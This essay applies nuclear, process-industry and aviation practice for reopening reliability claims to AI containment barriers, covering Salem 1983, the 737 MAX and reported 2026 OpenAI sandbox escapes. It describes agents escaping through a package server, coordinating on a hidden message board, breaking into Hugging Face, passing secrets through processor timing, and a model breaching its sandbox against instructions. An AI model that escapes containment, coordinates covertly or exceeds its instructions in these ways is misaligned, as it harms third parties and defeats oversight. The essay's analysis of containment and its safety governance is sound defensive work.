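A failure count at or below target is acceptable, though operators should still consider removing the causes. A count above target calls for an analysis of the causes, and the operator must consider measures to reduce future failures. This trigger is sensitive because detectors that perform exactly as designed would exceed four failures in about 44% of years. That sensitivity is tolerable because exceeding the target leads to an investigation and does not by itself shut anything down.

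Changing how often staff test the equipment requires stronger evidence. The operator estimates the failure rate from experience alone and calculates a 90% confidence interval. If the estimate is more than twice the design rate and the whole interval lies above that rate, the operator must halve the time between tests. For the 500 detectors, halving requires nine failures in a year, a count that detectors failing at the design rate would reach in only about 3.5% of years. If the estimate is less than half the design rate and the whole interval lies below that rate, the operator may consider doubling the time between tests, but must also check, for example, whether staff recorded every failure.

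Halving the test interval works for a detector because it offsets a doubled failure rate, but testing a firewall more often doesn't fix a design flaw. Hauge and Lundteigen similarly recommend that when failures share an identifiable cause, such as a repeated calibration error, engineers find and remove the cause instead of testing more. Most failures of an AI barrier are likely to be of this kind.

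The rules can also lead to less frequent testing after a dangerous failure. In one worked example, 35 valves had one failure in three years, while the design rate predicted between two and three, so the calculation extends the test interval from 12 months to 18. Extending the interval is reasonable for valves that fail in familiar ways, but it would be reckless after an agent's first escape by an unknown route.

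The guidelines also allow for a "burn-in phase" in which early failures from installation or poor quality don't count. But on the Bayesian calculation, an early failure is the strongest warning that the argument is wrong. A laboratory could still have a burn-in phase for a new barrier, but it should give the barrier no credit until the phase is over.

Hauge, Lundteigen and Rausand (2009) report that industry projects have tested the approach, in *Updating the failure rates and test intervals in the operational phase*. They found that reviewing the failure records was slow but valuable in itself, and that common cause failures deserved more attention. SINTEF has since revised the guidelines, and its *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023) still includes methods for updating failure rates and test intervals.

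### Process plants and American reactors

IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for these systems, requires operators to compare experience with the design but leaves the thresholds to them. The first edition (IEC, 2003) required procedures for checking whether dangerous failures occur at the rate the designers assumed, and whether demands occur as often as the risk assessment assumed. It also required operators to analyse every discrepancy between the system's expected and actual behaviour, including the causes of demands and false shutdowns. A note adds that they should consider deciding in advance what to do if the failure rate is too high. IEC published a second edition in 2016, and *Functional safety* (IEC, 2020) explains the changes, including those to performance metrics.

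In Norway, the industry has made these duties a yearly routine. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (2020) recommends that operators count the year's dangerous hidden failures for each type of equipment, compare them with the plant's own limits and recalculate the failure rates. Operators should also review the number of demands, meaning the times a safety function had to act. If a function acts more often than its specification assumed, it is outside its design limits even if it worked every time, and the operator should consider further protection.

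American nuclear plants use closer monitoring as an intermediate step. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its Maintenance Rule, 10 CFR 50.65, in 1991, and the rule took effect in 1996. According to the NRC's *Operating Reactor Maintenance Effectiveness*, plant owners must monitor whether their maintenance keeps safety equipment able to do its job. They must also monitor some other equipment, such as equipment whose failure could disable a safety function.

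Equipment normally stays in category (a)(2), where the owner relies on preventive maintenance and checks the results against performance criteria, such as a maximum number of failures or hours out of service. If the equipment no longer meets its criteria, the owner has to consider moving it to category (a)(1), which requires setting specific goals, monitoring the equipment against them and taking corrective action if it misses them. The equipment can return to (a)(2) once its performance recovers. The owner chooses the numbers, in proportion to the equipment's importance for safety, but NRC inspectors compare the failures in plant documents with those the owner counted under the rule.

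The laboratory could borrow the intermediate category for a barrier that fails more often than expected but not often enough to reach the threshold for reopening. It would review every demand on that barrier instead of a sample, and set a date by which performance must improve. Closer monitoring can't replace reopening, however. A pump in category (a)(1) may still be fit for service, and separate conditions in the reactor's licence cover what the operator must do if it isn't. A laboratory without such conditions could monitor a broken barrier closely and still claim its full reliability in the assurance case.

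### Too many alarms or too few

A threshold that is too low can make the reviews worthless. Suppose the laboratory tests monitoring every month with 100 staged escapes. The claimed PFD is 0.01, so one miss a month is normal. If one miss reopens the claim, a monitor that meets the claim will trigger between seven and eight reviews a year, and reviewers will soon expect to find nothing. With a threshold of four misses, the same monitor would trigger about one unnecessary review every four and a half years.

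Suppose the monitor deteriorates until its PFD is 0.05. A threshold of one miss will catch this in 99% of months, compared with 74% for a threshold of four. But if reviewers have begun to approve one case in three without a proper look, the lower threshold leads to a real review in only 66% of months. The higher threshold then catches the problem more often, and over two months of testing it has a 93% chance of doing so at least once.

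The number of failures that should trigger a review differs from barrier to barrier. One failure in a year is routine for a monitor that faces 1,200 staged escape attempts, but alarming for isolation that faces ten real ones. A laboratory-wide rule such as "three failures trigger a review" would therefore be far too strict for the monitor and far too lax for isolation.

If the threshold is too high, staff have time to find a reason why each failure doesn't count, such as that an escape was a test artefact, or that the agent only got out because someone was changing the settings that day. Each explanation may be true, but if the laboratory removes every explained failure, the total never reaches the threshold. Under the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's guideline, staff should record failures as they found them and include software faults. The laboratory could also require someone outside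 the team that runs the barrier to approve any removal, and report the total with and without the removed cases.

Repairs raise a similar problem. Hauge and Lundteigen count all failures since the start of operation, unless engineers have redesigned the equipment, in which case they count only the period after the redesign. A developer that patches its firewall after every escape could use this rule to restart the count each time. The old failures don't measure the repaired firewall's PFD, but they are still evidence against the process that produced it, as they would be under ONR's test for software. The laboratory can start a new count for the PFD while keeping its increased doubt about the argument.

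### How severity moves the threshold

The more harm a barrier prevents, the less doubt the laboratory can accept before it reopens the claim. If isolation has a PFD of 0.1 and not 0.001, the laboratory should expect 0.01 harmful events a year and not 0.0001. A year of misplaced trust therefore adds 0.0099 events. Suppose that reopening the claim costs $500,000 in lost work and prevents this extra harm. Reopening is worth the money if:

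probability that the argument is wrong × 0.0099 × loss per event > $500,000

| Loss per harmful event | Reopen if the chance that the argument is wrong exceeds |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 51% |
| $1 billion | 5% |
| $10 billion | 0.5% |

A failure on the first demand raises the doubt to 84%, which justifies reopening the claim in all three cases. A failure after 20 successes raises it to 40%, which is enough to justify reopening at $1 billion but not at $100 million.

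Money is a crude measure for harms that include deaths, and a manager who wants to keep the agents running can lower the estimated loss until the calculation supports doing so. The estimate should be of the loss the barrier is meant to prevent, even if the escape that raised the doubt was harmless.

At $10 billion, the engineers' initial doubt of 5% is ten times the limit, so the laboratory should not have credited isolation with a PFD of 0.001 in the first place. Even 20 successes in a row would only reduce the doubt to about 0.6%, which is still slightly above the limit.

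## What to do once a claim is reopened

Reopening a barrier claim starts a procedure with seven steps:

1. Withdraw the barrier's credit and recompute the risk.
2. Stop or restrict operation until the new figure is tolerable.
3. Preserve the evidence.
4. Find the premise in the argument that failed.
5. Look for the same fault elsewhere.
6. Repair both the barrier and the argument.
7. Have someone independent accept the result.

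Identifying the failed premise should come before the repair, because until then nobody can judge whether a patch is adequate, and patching can destroy evidence. People are tempted to patch first because that lets work resume soonest.

### Withdrawing the credit

Suppose an agent gets past the hypothetical laboratory's network isolation. Giving isolation no credit means setting its PFD to 1:

10 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.1 harmful events a year

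The laboratory should now expect harm once in ten years instead of once in 10,000. This assumes that the barrier's failure probability is 1, because the agent may be able to escape the same way every time. The Bayesian estimate of 0.084 was lower, but it depended on a guess about how bad a faulty barrier would be, so 1 is the safer assumption until someone has found the cause.

The laboratory had decided that it could tolerate 0.0001 harmful events a year. At the new rate, it uses up a whole year's allowance in a thousandth of a year, or just under nine hours. An investigation will probably take weeks, so normal work can't continue alongside it. Restricted work might:

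| Interim arrangement | Calculation | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|
| All agents keep running | 10 × 1 × 0.01 | 0.1 |
| A tenth of the agents keep running | 1 × 1 × 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A tenth keep running, with the outside cable unplugged (PFD 0.01) | 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| No agents run | 0 | 0 |

Only the last two arrangements are within the limit. The unplugged cable also needs its own barrier claim, because staff might plug it back in or overlook another connection.

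The table assumes that monitoring still works as claimed. If the agent got out with a stolen administrator account that also controls the monitor, the laboratory has to withdraw the credit for both barriers. The expected harm is then ten events a year, and the laboratory has to pause the agents. Pausing is expensive but feasible, as OpenAI showed more than once in 2026.

### Two failed shutdowns at Salem

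The procedure can't start if nobody notices the failure. In February 1983, a failure went unnoticed at the Salem nuclear station in New Jersey, run by Public Service Electric and Gas.

At Salem, the current that held up the control rods passed through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one would shut down the reactor. Each breaker had two devices that could open it. An undervoltage attachment released a latch when it lost voltage, and a shunt trip opened the breaker when it received current. The automatic protection system used only the undervoltage attachment, while the manual switch operated both.

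On 22 February, Unit 1 was starting up at 20% power when part of its electrical supply failed and water levels in the steam generators began to fall. The protection system signalled for a shutdown, but neither breaker opened. According to NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, the crew shut down the reactor by hand about three seconds later. They were reacting to the falling water levels and did not realise that the automatic system had failed.

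The crew then cleared the alarm panel without noting what had caused the automatic signal. Staff reviewed the shutdown without a formal procedure and concentrated on why the crew had acted by hand. Nobody read the computer's printout of the sequence of events closely enough before the plant started up again.

Three days later, at 12% power, both breakers failed to open on another low-water signal. This time the crew took 25 seconds to shut down the reactor and about half an hour to recognise that the automatic system had failed. Some operators could not say whether a red light on their panel meant that the system was signalling for a shutdown or that a breaker had opened. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) arrived the next day. Their questions led staff to re-examine the printout from 22 February, which showed the earlier failure.

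*Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983), a review for the NRC's commissioners, attributes the failures mainly to wear in the undervoltage attachments, made worse by poor lubrication and maintenance. Dirt and frequent use probably contributed.

The NRC later used the same method as the laboratory to calculate how close the reactor had come to damage. Its model normally gave the automatic shutdown a failure probability of 0.00028. For these events the analysts set that probability to 1, but kept a one in ten chance that the operators would not shut down the reactor by hand. The probability of core damage was 0.0023 for each event, or about one in 430. With the normal figure for automatic shutdown, the same accident sequences would have had a probability of about one in 1.6 million. The 0.0023 figure may be too high, because the model did not allow for the reactor's low power.

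The normal figure of 0.00028 already allowed for common causes. In the model, one breaker fails on 0.15% of demands, and the other then fails 19% of the time. The actual breakers were in much worse condition than these rates implied.

### Preserving the evidence

Salem's staff lubricated the failed attachments soon after the second event, and then nobody could make them fail again. The manufacturer, Westinghouse, examined one and could not rule out friction as the cause, because the handling and the fresh lubricant would have hidden it. The NRC's follow-up programme included instructions to its regional offices on preserving evidence after an incident.

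After an agent escapes from an AI cluster, a patch, a restart or an automatic clean-up job can destroy evidence of how it got out. Before anyone changes the firewall, staff should copy its settings and traffic logs, save the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and record which version of the model was running. Cutting the power erases working memory, so staff may prefer to disconnect the cluster from the network, suspend the job and save its memory. They should do this only if they are sure that the agent can't act in the meantime, since it is better to lose evidence than to allow a second escape.

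### Finding the premise that failed

An investigation that concludes only that the latch stuck explains why the breaker failed, but not why people trusted it. In *Failure Analysis and the Safety-Case Lifecycle* (2004), William Greenwell, Elisabeth Strunk and John Knight of the University of Virginia proposed using the safety case to guide the investigation. If a system failed despite a convincing safety case, the argument probably contained a fallacy, a step where the reasons given did not justify the conclusion.

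Investigators start with the safety case as it stood before the failure. They use the evidence from the failure to find which claims were false, and then examine the reasoning that made each one look true. They write a new argument without the fallacy and work out how the system must change to make it valid. If there was no written safety case, they must first reconstruct the argument that people were relying on.

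One of their examples is a system that warns American air traffic controllers when an aircraft is dangerously low. At Guam, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had suppressed these warnings across almost the whole area around the airport because too many were false alarms. In August 1997 a Korean Air jumbo jet hit a hill on its approach, and 228 people died. Nothing in the warning system had broken. The fallacy was to assume that the system still protected aircraft after the FAA suppressed the warnings.

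The same method works on Salem. The argument that the reactor would shut down automatically depended on premises like these:

| Premise | What the investigation found |
|---|---|
| Staff maintain the breakers properly | They had done no preventive maintenance since installation, and the company did not know of Westinghouse's 1974 recommendations |
| Tests reveal a worn breaker | Staff tested each breaker's undervoltage attachment every two months, which the NRC judged ineffective |
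| Staff handle the breakers as safety equipment | The plant's equipment list omitted them, and staff classified a repair in January 1983 as unrelated to safety |
| Both breakers are unlikely to fail together | Both had the same worn type of attachment and the same poor maintenance |

Replacing the attachments would have left all four premises false.

A barrier can fail by chance even when the reasoning behind the claim was sound. Investigators may find that this happened if the failure was of a kind the claim allowed for.

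### Looking for the same fault elsewhere

Once investigators know which premise failed, they can search for other places that depend on it. At Salem, the misclassified repair suggested that staff might have treated other safety equipment as ordinary. The company reviewed about 15,670 work orders that it had classified as unrelated to safety and sent roughly 4,100 of them to engineers for closer review. It found 35 that staff had misclassified under the rules of the time. The NRC examined about 300 of the doubtful orders and found no significant effect on safety apart from the breakers.

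NRC's *Issue 75* reports that the agency also extended the search beyond the company, telling every plant to identify breakers with undervoltage attachments in its other safety systems and to check how it maintained them. A wider search could have come earlier, because the NRC had warned plants about closely related problems in 1977, 1979 and 1981, and *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* mentions reports of earlier cases in which one of a pair of these breakers had failed.

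The laboratory should look for the premise that failed as well as the product that failed. If an agent smuggled data out in DNS lookups, the failed premise could be that approved services can carry only approved content. That would also cast doubt on the server that supplies software packages, which staff could miss if they only fixed the DNS server and checked others of the same make.

### Repairing the barrier and the argument

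Salem's history shows why repairing the hardware is not enough. On 6 January 1983, one of Unit 2's two breakers failed on a real demand. Staff cleaned, lubricated and adjusted its attachment and those on Unit 1's breakers, under the supervision of a Westinghouse representative. Both of Unit 1's breakers worked on 20 February, but both failed two days later.

Before restart in the spring, the company fitted new attachments. Each had to pass 25 trials at the factory and ten more once installed. By the formula for failure-free demands, 35 trials support a PFD of only about 0.08 for one breaker at 95% confidence, so the NRC also needed other grounds for permitting the restart. It judged the cause sufficiently clear, and the company agreed to test the breakers before each start-up and service them every six months. The company also promised to finish a longer test programme by October.

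An NRC task force studied what the events meant for other reactors and published its findings as NUREG-1000. *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), usually called Generic Letter 83-28, turned those findings into duties for every plant that July. The most relevant duty is the post-trip review. After any unscheduled shutdown, the operator must fully understand both its cause and how the safety equipment responded before restarting the reactor. Even if the outcome was good, the operator must therefore check whether the barriers worked. A review like this after 22 February would probably have found the failed breakers before the reactor ran again.

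The letter also required Westinghouse plants to connect the automatic system to the shunt trip, so that one worn attachment could no longer keep a breaker closed. In 1984 the NRC went further with 10 CFR 50.62, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*. An anticipated transient without scram is a foreseeable disturbance after which the automatic shutdown fails. The rule requires pressurised-water reactors to have equipment, diverse from the shutdown system, that starts the auxiliary feedwater pumps and stops the turbine if this happens. Reactors from two other manufacturers also need a second, diverse way to drop the control rods, but Westinghouse reactors such as Salem's do not.

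This diverse equipment limits the consequences even if the rods stay up. In the most severe case the NRC considered for Salem, stopping the turbine within about 90 seconds would keep the pressure within design limits.

At an NRC advisory committee meeting in May 1983, W. Kerr asked how a diverse shutdown system would fix a failure that came from poor maintenance and poor management, according to the minutes. The objection is fair, because a company that neglects two breakers may neglect the diverse equipment too. But such equipment is less likely to fail at the same time as the breakers, and it protects against causes that nobody has thought of. Salem needed both the diverse equipment and the changes to maintenance.

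The hypothetical laboratory would repair its argument by rewriting the barrier claim. If the DNS route defeated isolation, the laboratory might block all outside DNS lookups. It would then add to the claim a validity condition that no machine in the cluster can reach an outside DNS server, a daily check of that condition, and a new PFD based on tests of the altered firewall.

### The 737 MAX between two crashes

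The FAA had to decide whether to let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Flight control software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time, had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high.

The pilots were the barrier against such a fault. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that they would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and counter it within seconds, using an existing procedure that cuts power to the motor involved. But Boeing had not told most pilots that MCAS existed, and it had tested their response without the other alarms that the same sensor fault would set off. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result catastrophic, according to a 2020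 report by a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives.

The day before the crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. A third pilot riding in the cockpit helped them work out that they should cut the power, and they landed safely. Their report left out important details, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for this fault to the flight manual. Boeing began work on new software, and the aircraft kept flying. In early December the FAA estimated that leaving the software unchanged would lead to about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds, which is a PFD of 0.01 for the pilots.

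A rough calculation shows how much depended on that number. The estimate of 15 crashes, with one crew in 100 failing, implies about 1,500 occasions on which a crew would have to respond. The FAA assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. If each flew for 30 years, that is about one occasion per 100 aircraft a year. With some 350 aircraft in service, that rate implies between one and two occasions in the 19 weeks after the Lion Air crash. The chance of another crash in that time was between 1% and 2% if one crew in 100 would fail, but a crash was likely if every crew would fail.

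The FAA had reasons for its decision. Pilots already trained for a similar fault, the new instructions told them what to look for, and one crew had saved its aircraft without any instructions. Regulators often allow flights to continue under interim measures while a manufacturer prepares a repair, and 15 crashes spread over decades meant a small risk in the first few months.

But the barrier had failed on one of its two demands on this aircraft, and a barrier with a PFD of 0.01 would fail at least once in two demands only about 2% of the time. Neither crew had the new instructions, so we can't tell from those two flights how well pilots would do with them. That was a reason to run trials with ordinary crews and a realistic set of alarms before giving the pilots any credit. Instead, the interim measure relied on the barrier that had just failed, and on the assumption that it now worked 99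 times in 100.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. The pilots cut the power to the motor, but they were flying too fast to move the tail back by hand. When they restored the power, the software pushed the nose down again. The instructions had not dealt adequately with this situation. Regulators in other countries grounded the aircraft within days, and the FAA did so on 13 March.

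The 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months in the United States. The revised software compares two sensors, pushes the nose down only once per event and leaves the pilots with enough control to overcome it. The FAA also required simulator training. These changes reduced how often pilots would have to respond, and made it more plausible that they would respond correctly when they had to.

### Who should hold the power to reopen

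The Office for Nuclear Regulation wants operational line managers to own the safety case, because the owner must understand how the plant runs. The drawback is that these managers are usually also responsible for output. Dircks's evaluation found that Salem's operator had not been aggressive in finding and correcting its own problems, though it responded when outsiders pointed them out.

A laboratory can let anyone on duty stop the agents, and require the claim's owner to reopen the claim as soon as a listed trigger occurs, without first deciding whether the trigger was serious. It can allow only someone who does not report to the managers running the agents to accept the claim again.

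The Salem review removed similar discretion from the control room. Operators had been checking the overall state of the plant before shutting it down. The revised procedure required them to act as soon as their panel clearly showed a demand for a shutdown, and to analyze the situation later.

Independent acceptance also caught mistakes in the repair. The diagrams in Salem's new maintenance procedure showed a device that the plant's breakers did not have. Only one of five sampled operators who had just completed training could list all seven steps for a manual shutdown without error. The company corrected the diagrams and agreed to have every operator practise the steps before restart.

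Outside review takes time, and the reviewers may know less about the system than the people who run it. Salem's post-trip procedure limited these problems by matching the level of approval to the amount of doubt. The operations manager could authorise a restart if the cause was clear and all the equipment had worked. Otherwise, a review committee had to examine the event, and the general manager decided whether to restart. A laboratory could use the same approach for stops that turn out to be false alarms, but a confirmed barrier failure should always go to someone outside line management.

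Even a good division of power can fail if people come to accept failures as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the shuttle's damaged seals. She found that engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Each time a seal came back damaged, they analysed it, concluded that the risk was acceptable and recorded the decision. They then judged the next flight against the damage they had already accepted, so no single decision looked like a large step.

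By the evening before the launch, the burden of proof had reversed. Engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against launching in the cold. Managers challenged them to show that it was unsafe. The engineers could not do so with the data they had, and the company withdrew its objection.

The laboratory could slip in the same way if staff explain away each escape, until one a month seems normal as long as monitoring catches it. To prevent this, they should compare every failure with the PFD in the original claim, not with last month's count. Any exception should have an expiry date, and whoever wants to renew it should have to show that it is safe.

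Whoever accepts a repaired barrier at the laboratory needs a budget that the managers running the agents do not control. NASA set up a new safety office after the Challenger accident, but in 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up after a piece of foam struck its wing. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. The accident investigators found that much of NASA's safety staff still got its funding from the programmes it was supposed to check.

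## The containment failures of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline of what the agents did and when staff noticed, timed to the minute. The report contains no safety case for the test environment, so readers have to reconstruct the safety argument from how engineers built it.

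### What OpenAI was relying on

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI wanted to see the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the classifiers that block hacking in its products. The monitors that read a model's reasoning did not cover these tests either, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

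Network isolation therefore had to provide nearly all of the protection. In effect, OpenAI was claiming that no agent could reach the internet from the test environment, whatever it tried. The company says it had tested and validated the sandbox, but it gives no failure rate and does not say how capable the test attackers were. The claim needed at least five premises, and all of them failed:

| Premise | What happened |
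|---|---|
| Agents have no route to the internet | They had no direct route, but they could use a server that supplied software packages, and that server was online |
| Agents can't find unknown flaws in the software around them | They found several in the package server |
| Each agent works alone | Many used the same server with the same credential, and they turned it into a message board |
| Agents stop when they can't do a task | They rarely gave up, even on tasks that may be impossible |
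| Staff will stop a test if agents behave dangerously | Staff saw signs in May and June, and the work continued |

On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. The outbound network controls blocked the attempt, so the agent went through the package server instead. This disproved the claim "no agent can reach the internet" but not the narrower claim "the network blocks direct connections", so the wording of the barrier's function would have mattered.

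OpenAI's choice of tasks also raised the number of demands. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as any other. In later experiments, OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's production software and instructions could make it over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. A change of that size would cut the hypothetical laboratory's escape attempts from 1,000 a year to ten, with the same firewall.

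### From the first signs to the breach

The events below come from the technical report, except for the earlier cases in the first row, which come from ChinaTechNews' *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026). In those cases, developers affiliated with Alibaba found a model trying to mine cryptocurrency after an unauthorised connection to an outside server, and Anthropic's Mythos model emailed the company's head of model safety that it was on the internet.

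| Date in 2026 | Event | Reason to reopen the claim |
|---|---|---|
| March and April | Models at two other companies make unexpected outside connections | Failure elsewhere, if OpenAI knew of it |
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the package server, the first known case | None on its own |
| 8 May | An agent in training tries to reach the internet through the server and fails | A new kind of demand |
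| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on the server for other agents | A shared dependency |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server | Failure on a real demand; the validation had missed a route |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights on the server | Failure of a second control |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | A precursor that staff have now seen |
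| 5 July | After a crash, staff discover the takeover and shut the server down | The same failure, now confirmed |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume with a rebuilt server | A changed configuration |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through a different flaw | Failure of the repaired barrier |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Actual harm |
| 19 July | A second alert leads staff to stop the tests | |
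| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack | |

The attempt on 8 May failed, but it should have changed OpenAI's idea of the demands on the isolation. The agent was working on a spreadsheet task and attacked the package server to reach links it could not open. This was evidence that tasks other than hacking tests could also challenge the isolation.

By 26 May, 46 days before the first break-in at Hugging Face, the isolation barrier had failed at its stated function by a route its designers had not allowed for. One failure of that kind is enough to reopen a reliability claim, without any statistics. The laboratory could no longer have relied on isolation, and its reasoning monitors did not cover the hacking tests, so it would have had to use a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1 for both barriers. Harm would then be as frequent as the attempts, so the only safe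 choices were to stop the agents or remove the server.

### Why nobody stopped the tests

An internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, the on-call staff traced their alert to agents using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. Yet OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July, and who could have kept the tests closed, did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

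OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff advised against stopping. One likely reason is that agents are supposed to hack during a hacking test, so an agent scanning a network looks as if it is doing its job. The same scan by an agent filling in a spreadsheet would look alarming. The staff also had no written claim to compare the alert with. If they had been given one, such as "no agent can use the package server to reach another system", they would have known that it was no longer true.

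The response in July was better, but it ended too soon. Staff took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the server's manufacturer, JFrog. They also removed the shared credential and blocked the routes they knew about. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it less than 48 hours later. Like Salem's staff with their circuit breakers, OpenAI had repaired the parts that failed but still relied on a failed premise, that agents could safely use a server with its own internet connection.

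Rebuilding the server wiped the message board but could not undo what the research model had learned, because OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when the board existed. On 8 July, the model's agents found another way to leave messages and built a new board.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert that finally led to a response came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took over a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to disable the monitoring. But defeating isolation had given them a possible way to interfere with the monitor too, so nobody could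 have justified multiplying the two barriers' probabilities of failure on demand as if they were independent.

### The August pause and the single-compromise rule

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the research model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could resume. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold.

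Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted parts of AI development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. It also had a second reason to pause. On 7 August, it had said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its Astra model. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long the barrier failure alone would have stopped the work.

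The most useful change was a new design rule that compromising one workload or one supporting service must not, by itself, give agents unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks. Reviewers can check this without estimating probabilities. They assume that agents control a given service and trace what the agents can reach from it, a test the old package server would have failed.

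The rule has gaps, though. It allows designs in which two compromises are enough to break containment, and one stolen administrator account could cause both. It covers services that agents take over but does not clearly cover settings that staff misconfigure. OpenAI had also only begun to implement its new requirements when it announced them.

### The September escape

The next failure came on 20 September, when a research model in training exploited a DNS misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet. Published accounts suggest that this single misconfiguration was enough to give it that access. OpenAI had warned in its technical report 25 days earlier that agents might find and abuse a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment.

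The company's response was much faster than in July:

| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| From internet access to the alert that led to action | 11 and a half days | within 15 minutes |
| From the alert to stopping | 5 and a half hours before staff began | about 2 and a half hours |

The second row is less impressive because the run continued for 2.5 hours, five times as long as OpenAI's August rule allowed for ruling out a false alarm. The weak part of the response in July had been detection, but this time it was the decision to stop the run. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, notes that American lawmakers were pushing for AI kill switches at the time. OpenAI announced its own answer, Control Room, in November.

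OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. This came much closer to properly reopening a claim than the two-day repair in July, because the company stopped relying on the isolation for every model at the highest level, not only for the run where it had failed, and added protections before work resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI published its proposal for training safety cases on 28 September, during the halt. The proposal's rule on pausing affected runs would have applied on 26 May, and on 27 June it would have taken the decision away from the on-call staff. But the rule works only if someone recognises that an observation bears on the safety case and tells the case's owners. The team that saw agents on the internet in May would have needed to know that a safety case existed and that its observation contradicted the case.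 According to IT之家, OpenAI accepts that safety cases will slow its releases and expects them to give it more confidence in going ahead.

OpenAI is also writing rules for when staff must escalate a concern. Its planned triggers include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. An attempt counts even if it fails, so the events of 8 and 12 May would both qualify.

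### Training without the internet

In October OpenAI moved the training of its new models offline, as TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* describes. Anthropic had done the same earlier that month. Because browsing helps agents become more capable, OpenAI built an imitation of the internet, with its own search index, copies of web pages and a message board. Agents can search and collaborate there without accessing anyone else's systems.

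Running the cluster offline removes the premise that failed in July, because no request needs to leave the cluster and so no internet-connected package server has to tell harmless requests from harmful ones. Agents will probably also try to cross the boundary less often, since they have less reason to look outside for a web page they can find inside the cluster.

OpenAI then told teams of agents to attack the new defences. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the agents escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new paths to the internet. In another trial, agents on separate tasks exchanged secrets through the timing of a shared processor, with no network connection or shared file. OpenAI has fixed several flaws and updated its monitoring to look for this kind of communication, but TecnoAndroid reports that the danger remains.

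For a barrier claim, these count as test failures. They led to repairs, as such tests are meant to, but they also show that hardening a virtual machine is not enough to justify a claim that it will hold against agents this skilled. OpenAI's statement of 18 November, that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone, follows from this evidence as much as from the evidence of July. The statement reverses the claim behind the ExploitGym tests, where isolation was almost the only barrier.

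### A model that OpenAI paused and then restored

On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a different episode involving a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During internal use, staff gave the model a public benchmark and told it to post its results only on Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub. To do so, it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox. Earlier models had given up at that point.

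OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It restored limited access several weeks before the July announcement and says it has seen no serious circumvention since.

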